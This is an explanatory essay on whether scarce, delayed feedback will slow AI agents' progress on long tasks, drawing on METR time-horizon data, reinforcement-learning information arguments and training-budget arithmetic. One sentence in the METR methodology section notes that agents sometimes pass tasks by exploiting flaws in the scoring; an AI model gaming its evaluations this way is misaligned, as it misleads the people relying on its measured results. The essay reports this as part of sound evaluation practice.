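# Will scarce feedback on long tasks hold back AI agents?

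## The question and the background it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running code or searching the web. Agents improve largely through practice. They attempt tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when attempts are short and scores come quickly. As tasks grow from minutes to months, attempts become fewer, results arrive later, and it becomes harder to tell which decision caused the result. Some researchers and forecasters expect this scarcity of feedback to hold agents back on long tasks. Others accept the difficulty but think developers can find ways around it.

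Take two jobs a company might give an agent. One is to fix a bug in a program that has automatic tests. The agent reads the code, changes a few lines and runs the tests, which pass or fail within seconds. If they fail, the developer can restore the original code and let the agent try again, thousands of times if necessary.

The other job is running the launch of a new consumer product, which includes setting the price, choosing the packaging, winning over retailers and buying the advertising. It takes at least a year to tell whether the launch worked, and even then the verdict can change. Corsi (2021), in *How common is new product failure and when does it vary?*, tracked 83,719 new items in American shops and found that shoppers had stopped buying one in four after a year and about 40% after two years. Roughly one in five of the items that would have been scored as successes at twelve months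 therefore disappeared in their second year.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), names three conditions for a model to practise a task. The trainer must be able to reset the environment, it must be practical to make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to reward each one. The bug meets all three conditions. The launch fails the first two, since nobody can make shoppers forget a product and a second attempt takes another year. It only partly meets the third, because sales figures are easy to collect but arrive late and also reflect the economy, competitors and luck.

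### How developers train an agent

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Every token therefore provides feedback, and nobody has to write a grader.

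Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and gives much less feedback. Dwarkesh Patel illustrates the difference in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, using the unfinished sentence "The sky is". In pretraining, the model learns that the right word was "blue", whereas in reinforcement learning a model that guesses wrong learns only that its word was wrong and has to try another. A model with no prior knowledge might need as many guesses as there are words in its vocabulary, so reinforcement learning depends on pretraining to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes.

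Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, describe how the second stage works for agents. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take in an environment, such as a copy of a code repository or a replica of a booking website. It attempts the task, and a grader, usually a program or another language model with a marking scheme, scores the attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to favour whatever the successful attempts had in common. One complete attempt is called an episode.

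*AgentGym-RL* (2025), a framework for training agents over many turns, puts this in mathematical form. The agent receives an instruction *u*. At turn *k* the environment is in a state sₖ, and the agent draws an action aₖ from its policy π(· | sₖ), which assigns a probability to each possible action. The environment returns an observation oₖ and moves to a new state, sₖ₊₁ = T(sₖ, aₖ). After *N* turns the environment gives an outcome reward r(τ), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how fully the whole sequence τ completed the task. There is only one reward whether *N* is 5 or 5,000, and it does not show which turns determined the outcome.

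A model can learn from a single number because training compares attempts. In a common method, the model attempts the same task many times, and a formula called the policy gradient is used to make the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Making 128 attempts is routine for a bug fix, but for a product launch it would mean launching the same product into the same market 128 times.

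Training agents on real work does not remove this difficulty. Feng (2026) points out in *Learning on the job* that developers then don't need to build a simulated setting, but they cannot replay the interactions. If an agent gives a customer a bad answer, it cannot return to the same moment and try again, so there is no second attempt to compare with the first.

### Four things that "long" can mean

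People call a task long for at least four reasons: it takes many steps, it uses many tokens, it would take a person many hours, or the evidence of success arrives late. Long tasks often have all four properties, so the properties are easy to confuse.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of steps it requires, meaning sequential decisions or actions. It separates this from context, the amount of text that a model can attend to at once. An agent can take thousands of steps with a short context if the software around it keeps summarising what has happened. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested the effect of step count by setting agents tasks with the same decision rules and the same reasoning but different numbers of actions. The added length was enough to make training severely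 unstable.

Tokens matter mainly because each one takes computing power. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated in his 2025 post *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that training at the time used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. The longer tasks then under discussion would need 1 million to 100 million.

Researchers usually measure what agents can do by how long the same tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, rates each task by how long it takes skilled professionals. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. The agent may need far less time than the person.

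Finally, feedback delay is the calendar time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right. The rough examples below show how much the four can differ.

| Task | Steps | Tokens | Human working time | Feedback delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a small bug that has a test | Tens | Moderate | An hour | Seconds |
| Writing a long proof for a proof-checking program | Thousands | Very many | Months | Minutes or less |
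| Finding one clause in a huge contract | Few | Very many | A day | Minutes, if the grader has the answer |
| Choosing between two job candidates | One | Few | A minute | Years |
| Running a product launch | Thousands | Very many | Months | A year or more |

Each kind of length affects feedback differently. Extra tokens make an attempt cost more, extra steps make its result harder to explain, and a long delay postpones learning even when the attempt cost little. Human working time has none of these effects directly. A rising time horizon on tasks that a program can grade is therefore good evidence that agents can do more work, but weak evidence that they can learn from results that take a year to arrive. For example, an agent can easily practise the proof despite its enormous length, but would find it very hard to practise the tiny hiring decision.

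### The bottleneck argument

The case for a feedback bottleneck has four premises.

1. Longer tasks give fewer attempts.
2. Each attempt yields little information.
3. The result is hard to attribute to particular decisions.
4. Nothing else supplies the missing skill.

If all four hold, agents will improve at long tasks more slowly than at short ones, or stop improving.

The first premise rests partly on arithmetic. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* notes that a fixed computing budget covers more short tasks than long ones, and that short tasks are also easier to make. Calendar time is a separate constraint. A developer can get a thousand results in two hours by running a thousand copies of a two-hour software task side by side, but the launch can't be copied this way because there is only one market.

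The philosopher Toby Ord gives the standard calculation for the second premise in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, whether the episode took a minute or a month. Ord adds that a grader can give partial marks and that some bits are worth much more than others, so the calculation sets an upper limit on the information in a score but does not show how useful that information is.

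The third premise concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to a later result. If a launch fails, the cause may be the price, a late delivery, or a rival's discount that had nothing to do with the agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods for language models, calls this the core bottleneck in both reasoning and agent training, and says it gets worse as episodes become more complex.

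These three premises each concern one factor in how much a model learns from long tasks: the number of attempts, the information in each attempt, and the share of that information that reaches the decisions that mattered. The amount learned depends roughly on the product of the three, so a large gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Even if all three are small, the argument still needs its fourth premise, because an agent might acquire the skill outside long episodes.

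In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-created the program that became Google Docs, gives reasons to believe the fourth premise. Three people built the first version of that program in about four months, fixing problems as they arose. Newman's next company, Scalyr, took dozens of engineers and ten years. Building Scalyr required skills the first project hadn't, such as spotting a pattern in a month of faults and fixing the whole category with one change. Newman also quotes an unpublished forecast for the opposing view that an agent that can split up work, notice its mistakes and plan will handle ever longer tasks by applying the same skills repeatedly.

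A shop run by an AI agent called Luna is a small real-world example that fits Newman's view. One of its founders told Good Morning America that Luna could do each of the shop's tasks individually but perhaps lacked "something more strategic". By then the shop had taken in $2,000 in revenue, had spent about $15,000 on stock, and was paying about $7,500 a month in rent. But a shop with a three-year lease is itself an example of slow feedback, and it is too early to tell from its losses how the venture will end.

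### Which premise each way round denies

Simulation is a reason to doubt that attempts must be few (premise 1). A program that imitates shoppers could run a thousand launches in a day, and the results would be useful if the simulated shoppers behaved enough like real ones. A surrogate measure, such as repeat purchases in the first month, would also allow more attempts, because each result would arrive sooner.

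Process rewards score single steps within an episode, which counters the claims that an attempt yields little information (premise 2) and that its result is hard to trace (premise 3). A value function is a learned estimate, made partway through a task, of how well the task will end. With one, attempts don't have to run to their end, as Patel observes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, which bears on premise 1. A sudden fall in the estimate also helps locate the bad decision, which bears on premise 3.

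Some methods try to work out which steps deserve credit from the final score alone. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent periodically summarizes its history and cites the turns it judges critical. Training compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task to decide which turns to reinforce more strongly. The method beat the strongest rival training methods on search and research tasks. It mainly answers premise 3. The environment still returns one number, so any extra information comes from the model's judgement of which turns mattered. The method also still needs several attempts at the same task.

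Splitting a long task into short ones that a program can check makes attempts plentiful and scores quick again for each part. This works for the whole task only if premise 4 is false, because it assumes that the whole requires no important skill beyond those needed for the parts. Newman's account of Scalyr is an objection to that assumption. Relying on transfer from short tasks contradicts premise 4 more directly. Lambert suspects that the industry already depends on such transfer. In his reading, OpenAI trained its Deep Research product to be reliable at the browsing and tool use that make up a long search, and got the long search itself by prompting the model and letting it run longer.

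Another reason people give for doubting premise 2 is that a learner can use what happens during an episode as well as its outcome. In Patel's example, an entrepreneur whose company fails learns very little from the fact that it failed and a great deal from what happened along the way. Companies and armed forces also have to learn from a few cases. An agent that could do the same would get far more than one bit from an episode.

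Most research has focused on the scores. Chen and colleagues find that, in both training and evaluation, a single final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. They also warn that if the signals used to train agents and those used to judge them rest on the same assumptions about progress, both may be wrong in the same direction.

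### How strong a conclusion?

Agents do worse on longer tasks, but this does not by itself show that scarce feedback is holding them back. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, which draws on experience at METR, lists other features of long tasks that could explain the failures. Long tasks tend to be vaguer and to need more specialised knowledge. They also give the model more chances to make a random mistake, differ more from the situations it was trained on, and require it to manage time and resources. Too little practice may be why models struggle with several of these features, but each problem could also have a separate remedy.

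People who believe in the bottleneck differ widely on how much it will hold agents back. The mildest view is that it will slow progress on long tasks. In an essay on timelines for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that improvement should be slower because an agent learning to use a computer may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly. This is plausible but hard to test, because even a fast trend might have been faster with better feedback.

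A stronger version of the claim is that progress stops at some task length. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* comes close to claiming this about one family of methods, in which a model learns the value of each action partly from its own estimate of what comes next. The essay puts the practical limit at about 100 meaningful decisions. That is a judgement about particular algorithms at a particular time, as the "yet" in the title indicates, and developers can train language-model agents by other methods. In the controlled experiments on step count, shortening the effective horizon also made training stable again, so a limit of this kind can change.

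The third version is that progress continues only where someone can check results quickly. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this version and against a general ceiling. Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of that work, largely on their own. The agents' taste and judgement lagged well behind and were improving more slowly.

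Greenblatt's explanation also complicates the argument from scarce training feedback. Quick checks help developers train the model, but they also help the agent while it works, since it can write its own tests, see what fails and try again. Greenblatt thinks the larger drop in performance comes when the agent can't check its own work, even if developers can still score that work for training. If so, much of the advantage on easily checked tasks comes from feedback during the task, and more training would not fully replace it.

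## How long a task agents can finish

If scarce feedback holds agents back on long tasks, their progress should slow as the tasks get longer. The best record for checking this comes from METR, which introduced the time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR estimates that the best agents' time horizon grew at an increasing rate, from about four minutes in March 2023 to about an hour in early 2025 and more than a day in November 2026.

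### How METR measures a time horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. The others take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

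METR then times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity on the tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (for two people, the square root of the product of their times), so one very slow attempt affects it less than it would affect an ordinary average. Where there are no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.

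These people come to each task with little background. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need far less time. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

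Next, METR has each agent attempt every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The agent's working time, usually several times shorter than a person's, does not affect the result.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's passes and failures. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula, which can be rearranged as

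p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts the same as going from one hour to two. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most likely.

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, whatever the value of β. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of two hours. If β is 0.5, the curve is shallower and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

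Both horizons come from one curve, so the second is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) notes that an agent that improves on the tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve becomes shallower even though the agent has not become worse at anything.

A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Later decisions in such a task depend on earlier ones, which makes the horizon relevant to the bottleneck argument.

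### From an hour to a day

In March 2025 the best models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons followed a similar trend but were roughly a fifth as long.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at about seven months, but for models released since 2023 it dropped from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. Some of that drop came from the choice of tasks, since the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

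The table gives the estimates on the new tasks for some of the leading models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
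| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The estimate in the last row comes after METR corrected a fitting mistake that had modestly inflated recent horizons. Its interval is so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the test as nearly saturated and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

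METR therefore needed harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old rate of seven months per doubling.

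### Small errors and long tasks

Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) offers a simple model of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing then decays in the way a radioactive substance does:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t. It is 50% at T50, the 50% horizon, 25% at twice that length and 12.5% at three times. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T50 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 of T50. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

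Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, count steps where Ord counts time. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one step's success does not affect the next, it gets through n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the number of steps it can manage:

steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If s is 0.5, an even chance of finishing, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 693. The length rises tenfold because the error rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score by less than one percentage point.

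This arithmetic weakens the bottleneck argument. If developers can halve an agent's error rate by training it on short tasks, its horizon doubles without any training on long ones. This is consistent with the findings of Kwa and colleagues, who attribute the growth they measured mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

But the formula assumes that a long task consists of the same kind of steps as a short one, and Newman's account of building Scalyr gives reason to doubt that. It also leaves out how steps affect each other. An agent can go back and correct a mistake it notices, but it may build the rest of its work on one it misses.

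The constant-failure-rate model summarizes average results reasonably well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both this model and METR's curve to AI models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the AI models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

METR's data fit a constant failure rate less well. The 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were about a fifth of the 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts about a third. For Claude Opus 4.6, figures in METR's note imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Part of that gap comes from how a strong model's failures on very easy tasks affect METR's curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to more than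 two hours.

A bigger problem for the model is that agents tend to fail the same tasks every time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused the failures, it would have had mixed results on nearly all the tasks.

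*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs at a given task all passed or all failed. The standard analysis, which treats the runs as independent, predicts about 60%. This suggests that agents often fail because they lack something a particular task requires, and that making fewer careless mistakes would not fix those failures.

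It also affects how much agents can learn from tasks beyond their current reach. With a constant failure rate, an agent would still complete one in 64 attempts at tasks six times as long as its 50% horizon. Some of the developers Barber and Denain interviewed would accept that rate for training. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, those tasks would be 162 hours long, or about a month of full-time work. But if the successes cluster on particular tasks, the agent will fail every attempt at many month-long tasks, and it will learn nothing from them in training that compares attempts.

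### How solid the numbers are

The mix of tasks matters more than anything else in the analysis. METR estimates that changing the mix could often double or halve a horizon. For example, leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well.

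The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR later found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR calculated that correcting for this could lower Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, though it had little confidence in the exact figure.

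Even a perfectly measured human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

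Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard ones did. The corrections were largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so they matter more for the early part of the record than for recent models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the chart was almost identical to METR's.

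They also point out that the same relationship may not hold beyond 30 hours, where METR's older task set ended. Difficulty could rise more steeply with length there, or hardly at all. If scarce feedback becomes a serious obstacle only for tasks lasting weeks, the steeper rise would appear beyond 30 hours.

The speed of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

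Horizons can move this much without changing the doubling time because the doubling time depends only on the ratio between successive horizons. If every task really took people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change it. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data cannot rule this out. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and true growth would probably be faster than measured.

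Even a reliable estimate of past growth leaves future growth uncertain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four different trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### What the trend can test

The length of task agents can finish has doubled faster and faster as it has grown from seconds to about a day. If longer tasks were much harder to learn in general, each doubling should have taken longer than the last. The trend is therefore good evidence against the idea that agents' progress slows simply because tasks take more human working time. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that scarce feedback slows progress somewhat, since developers also spent much more on training over these years.

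A program can check every task behind the trend, so each doubling of the horizon has added human working time while leaving the feedback delay close to zero. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own finding of faster AI progress may not apply as strongly to other kinds of work. It found the acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier.

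Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend extends to less tidy work. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is encouraging, but even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison is weak evidence about work with slow or disputed results.

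Agents appear to do worse on work that isn't scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at METR's judgement tasks than at coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that success rates inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter time horizons. Neither comparison isolates the effect of delayed feedback, because the tasks also differ in how vague they are and how much background they need. A direct test would give agents tasks that take people the same amount of time but produce results after different delays.

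## How many attempts, and how much information, a training budget buys

Suppose a developer's budget allows an agent to generate 10¹⁵ tokens during training. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, about what a hard mathematics problem needs, the budget covers 100 billion attempts. At a million tokens per attempt it covers a billion attempts, and at a billion tokens per attempt it covers a million.

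In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 model used about a million output tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. If token use grows in proportion to human working time, a billion tokens correspond to 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million episodes, in sets of 16 attempts at the same question, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. If those episodes averaged 10,000 tokens, the imaginary budget is nearly 20,000 times larger than DeepSeek's, yet it would allow only a million attempts at nine-month jobs, about a fifth as many. In sets of 16, those attempts would cover 62,500 different jobs.

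The computing power needed to practice long tasks therefore makes such practice expensive, but not impossible. How much the agent can learn also depends on how much information each result provides and how soon the result arrives.

### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result is informative only if it was uncertain beforehand. If *p* is the agent's chance of passing, the average information in a result, measured in bits, is

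H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 50% pass rate, each pass-or-fail result carries exactly one bit of information. At 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits because it is so unlikely, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt. The table applies both rates to the budget of 10¹⁵ tokens.

| Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Most information at a 50% pass rate | Most information at a 1% pass rate |
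|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 billion | 100 billion bits | 8 billion bits |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1 billion bits | 80 million bits |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million bits | 80,000 bits |

Agents also pass long tasks less often, so longer tasks tend to move a developer down the table and to the right. Developers can counter the shift to the right by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Dwarkesh Patel's essay on bits for the Dwarkesh Podcast gives two examples. A curriculum makes the tasks harder as the model improves, and in games a model can play an opponent almost as good as itself, which keeps its chance of winning near a half.

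The formula is symmetrical, so a 99% pass rate also yields only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out that this makes it expensive to train an agent to the very high reliability that many practical uses require. It also weakens the case that developers can lengthen an agent's horizon just by cutting its error rate on short tasks. An agent that passes 10,000-token tasks 99.9% of the time gets about 1.1 bits per million tokens from practising them, hardly more than the 1 bit it would get from a million-token task that it passes half the time.

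### Four lessons a year

Now suppose the result of each attempt takes 90 days to arrive. A developer who waits for the results, updates the model and tries again gets through about four rounds a year. Running more copies produces more results per round, but the number of rounds stays the same. R1-Zero's training consisted of 10,400 successive updates, which at 90 days each would take more than 2,500 years.

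That comparison is a little unfair, because a model can improve a lot in far fewer rounds. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, writes in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten updates. But even ten updates would take two and a half years.

The developer could also start a new batch of attempts every day. After the first 90 days, results would arrive daily, but each would come from a version of the model that was 90 days out of date. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expected that training on very long episodes would need methods that remain stable when the attempts are old. Millidge says the methods now used on language models handle old attempts poorly. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that learns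 from them can make training collapse. Older game-playing systems learned without difficulty from stored attempts of any age.

The calendar limit applies only when the delay comes from outside the computer. For example, more computing power doesn't make shoppers decide sooner whether to buy a product again.

### A million to one

Ord's main argument is that, for the same amount of computation, reinforcement learning on hour-long tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining. An untrained model can learn up to about 16 bits from each token of text, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Late in pretraining, when the next token is usually easy to guess, Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits. An agent practising hour-long tasks gets less than one bit from a million tokens.

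In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, August 2025), Steve Newman extends the point to training models on month-long projects, writing that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." That rate is for a single copy of the model. Ten thousand copies working in parallel could bring in up to 10,000 bits a month, if the developer had ten thousand projects to give them and could judge the results.

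Millidge replies that some bits are worth much more than others, which Ord concedes. Pretraining supplies a great deal of information, but nearly all of it is about predicting text, which helps with a task only incidentally. The very small amount that reinforcement learning supplies is all about whether the model succeeded. The model may therefore learn more from one relevant bit than from thousands of irrelevant ones.

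Millidge's best evidence compares two ways of training a model on its own attempts. Developers can train the model to predict every token of its successful attempts, which gives a signal at each token, or they can use reinforcement learning, which gives one score per attempt. Millidge reports that reinforcement learning does better in practice, though the first method should do much better if the number of bits were what mattered.

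Experiments by Thinking Machines also suggest that a model can learn a lot from a small amount of information. The company's researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The results contained at most 320,000 bits. The researchers then repeated the training with the original weights frozen, changing only a small add-on called an adapter. Training an adapter with 3 million parameters worked as well as retraining the whole model, so what the model learned from those attempts could fit into less than a two-thousandth of its size.

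Ord's ratio is therefore roughly right, but it is a poor guide to how much a model will improve. It is more useful for judging what kind of improvement to expect. Millidge agrees that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information, and concludes that it works only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour. To bring models closer, developers increasingly add an intermediate stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts text that resembles an agent's work.

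For long tasks, the disagreement is then about how far today's models are from being able to manage a month-long project. If they have most of the necessary skills, a few thousand well-targeted results might be enough. If such projects need skills that rarely appear in text or in shorter tasks, as Newman believes, a few thousand bits won't be enough to teach them. Ord guesses that the shortage will lead models to become very good at whatever they practise and improve less elsewhere. If so, it matters whether skills learned in short practice carry over to long tasks.

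Millidge's argument also assumes that the single bit is "all signal", which is nearly true for a mathematics answer but much less true for a product launch. Suppose good and bad launches are equally common, and the result is misleading three times in ten because of luck. Each result then carries at most 0.12 bits about whether the launch was good, so a developer would need more than eight launches to learn as much as from one reliable result.

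A more detailed score could make up for some of the loss. The launch, for example, produces sales figures by week and region, complaints and returns. Ord notes that a reward written as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits of information, though it is unclear whether a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Scoring individual steps would probably help most, if a grader can work out which ones deserve credit.

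### What more training has bought

Information theory sets only an upper limit, so in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Ord also looked at how much models had gained from extra reinforcement learning. He used charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. The charts plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, against computing power.

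When OpenAI let o1 use 100 times more computation to answer each question, its score rose from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times more computation in reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the slope for training is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training computation. The o3 chart looks similar, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

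These increases were affordable because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the total training cost. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers might get another jump or two in reasoning ability before they could no longer scale reinforcement learning this cheaply.

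Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure is based on little data, namely slopes read off a few points on charts whose horizontal-axis numbers OpenAI had removed. Better methods can also change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments that Epoch AI cites, an improved training recipe produced more than twice the slope of a standard one.

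Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five to ten times a year. If training attempts became cheaper at that rate, the same money would buy five to ten times as many attempts at a task of fixed length each year. But METR's latest measurements imply that the length of the tasks agents can complete grows about tenfold a year. If token use grows with task length, a developer who always trains on the longest tasks agents can complete would get about as many attempts for the same money as the year before, or somewhat fewer.

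Progress has so far held up better than Ord's conclusion might suggest, since METR found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling faster than before. This doesn't refute Ord, who allowed for further gains and was writing about only one source of them. Developers can also improve the base model and the practice tasks, or let the agent think for longer. Because AIME problems are short and have definite answers, the charts are evidence about the returns to more practice in general, and they can't show whether practice on long tasks yields less for the same budget.

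### Tasks an agent can grind

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel argues that agents don't improve quickly at every task whose result a program can check, though they should if computing power were the only constraint. They have improved much more slowly at using a computer the way an office worker does than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item.

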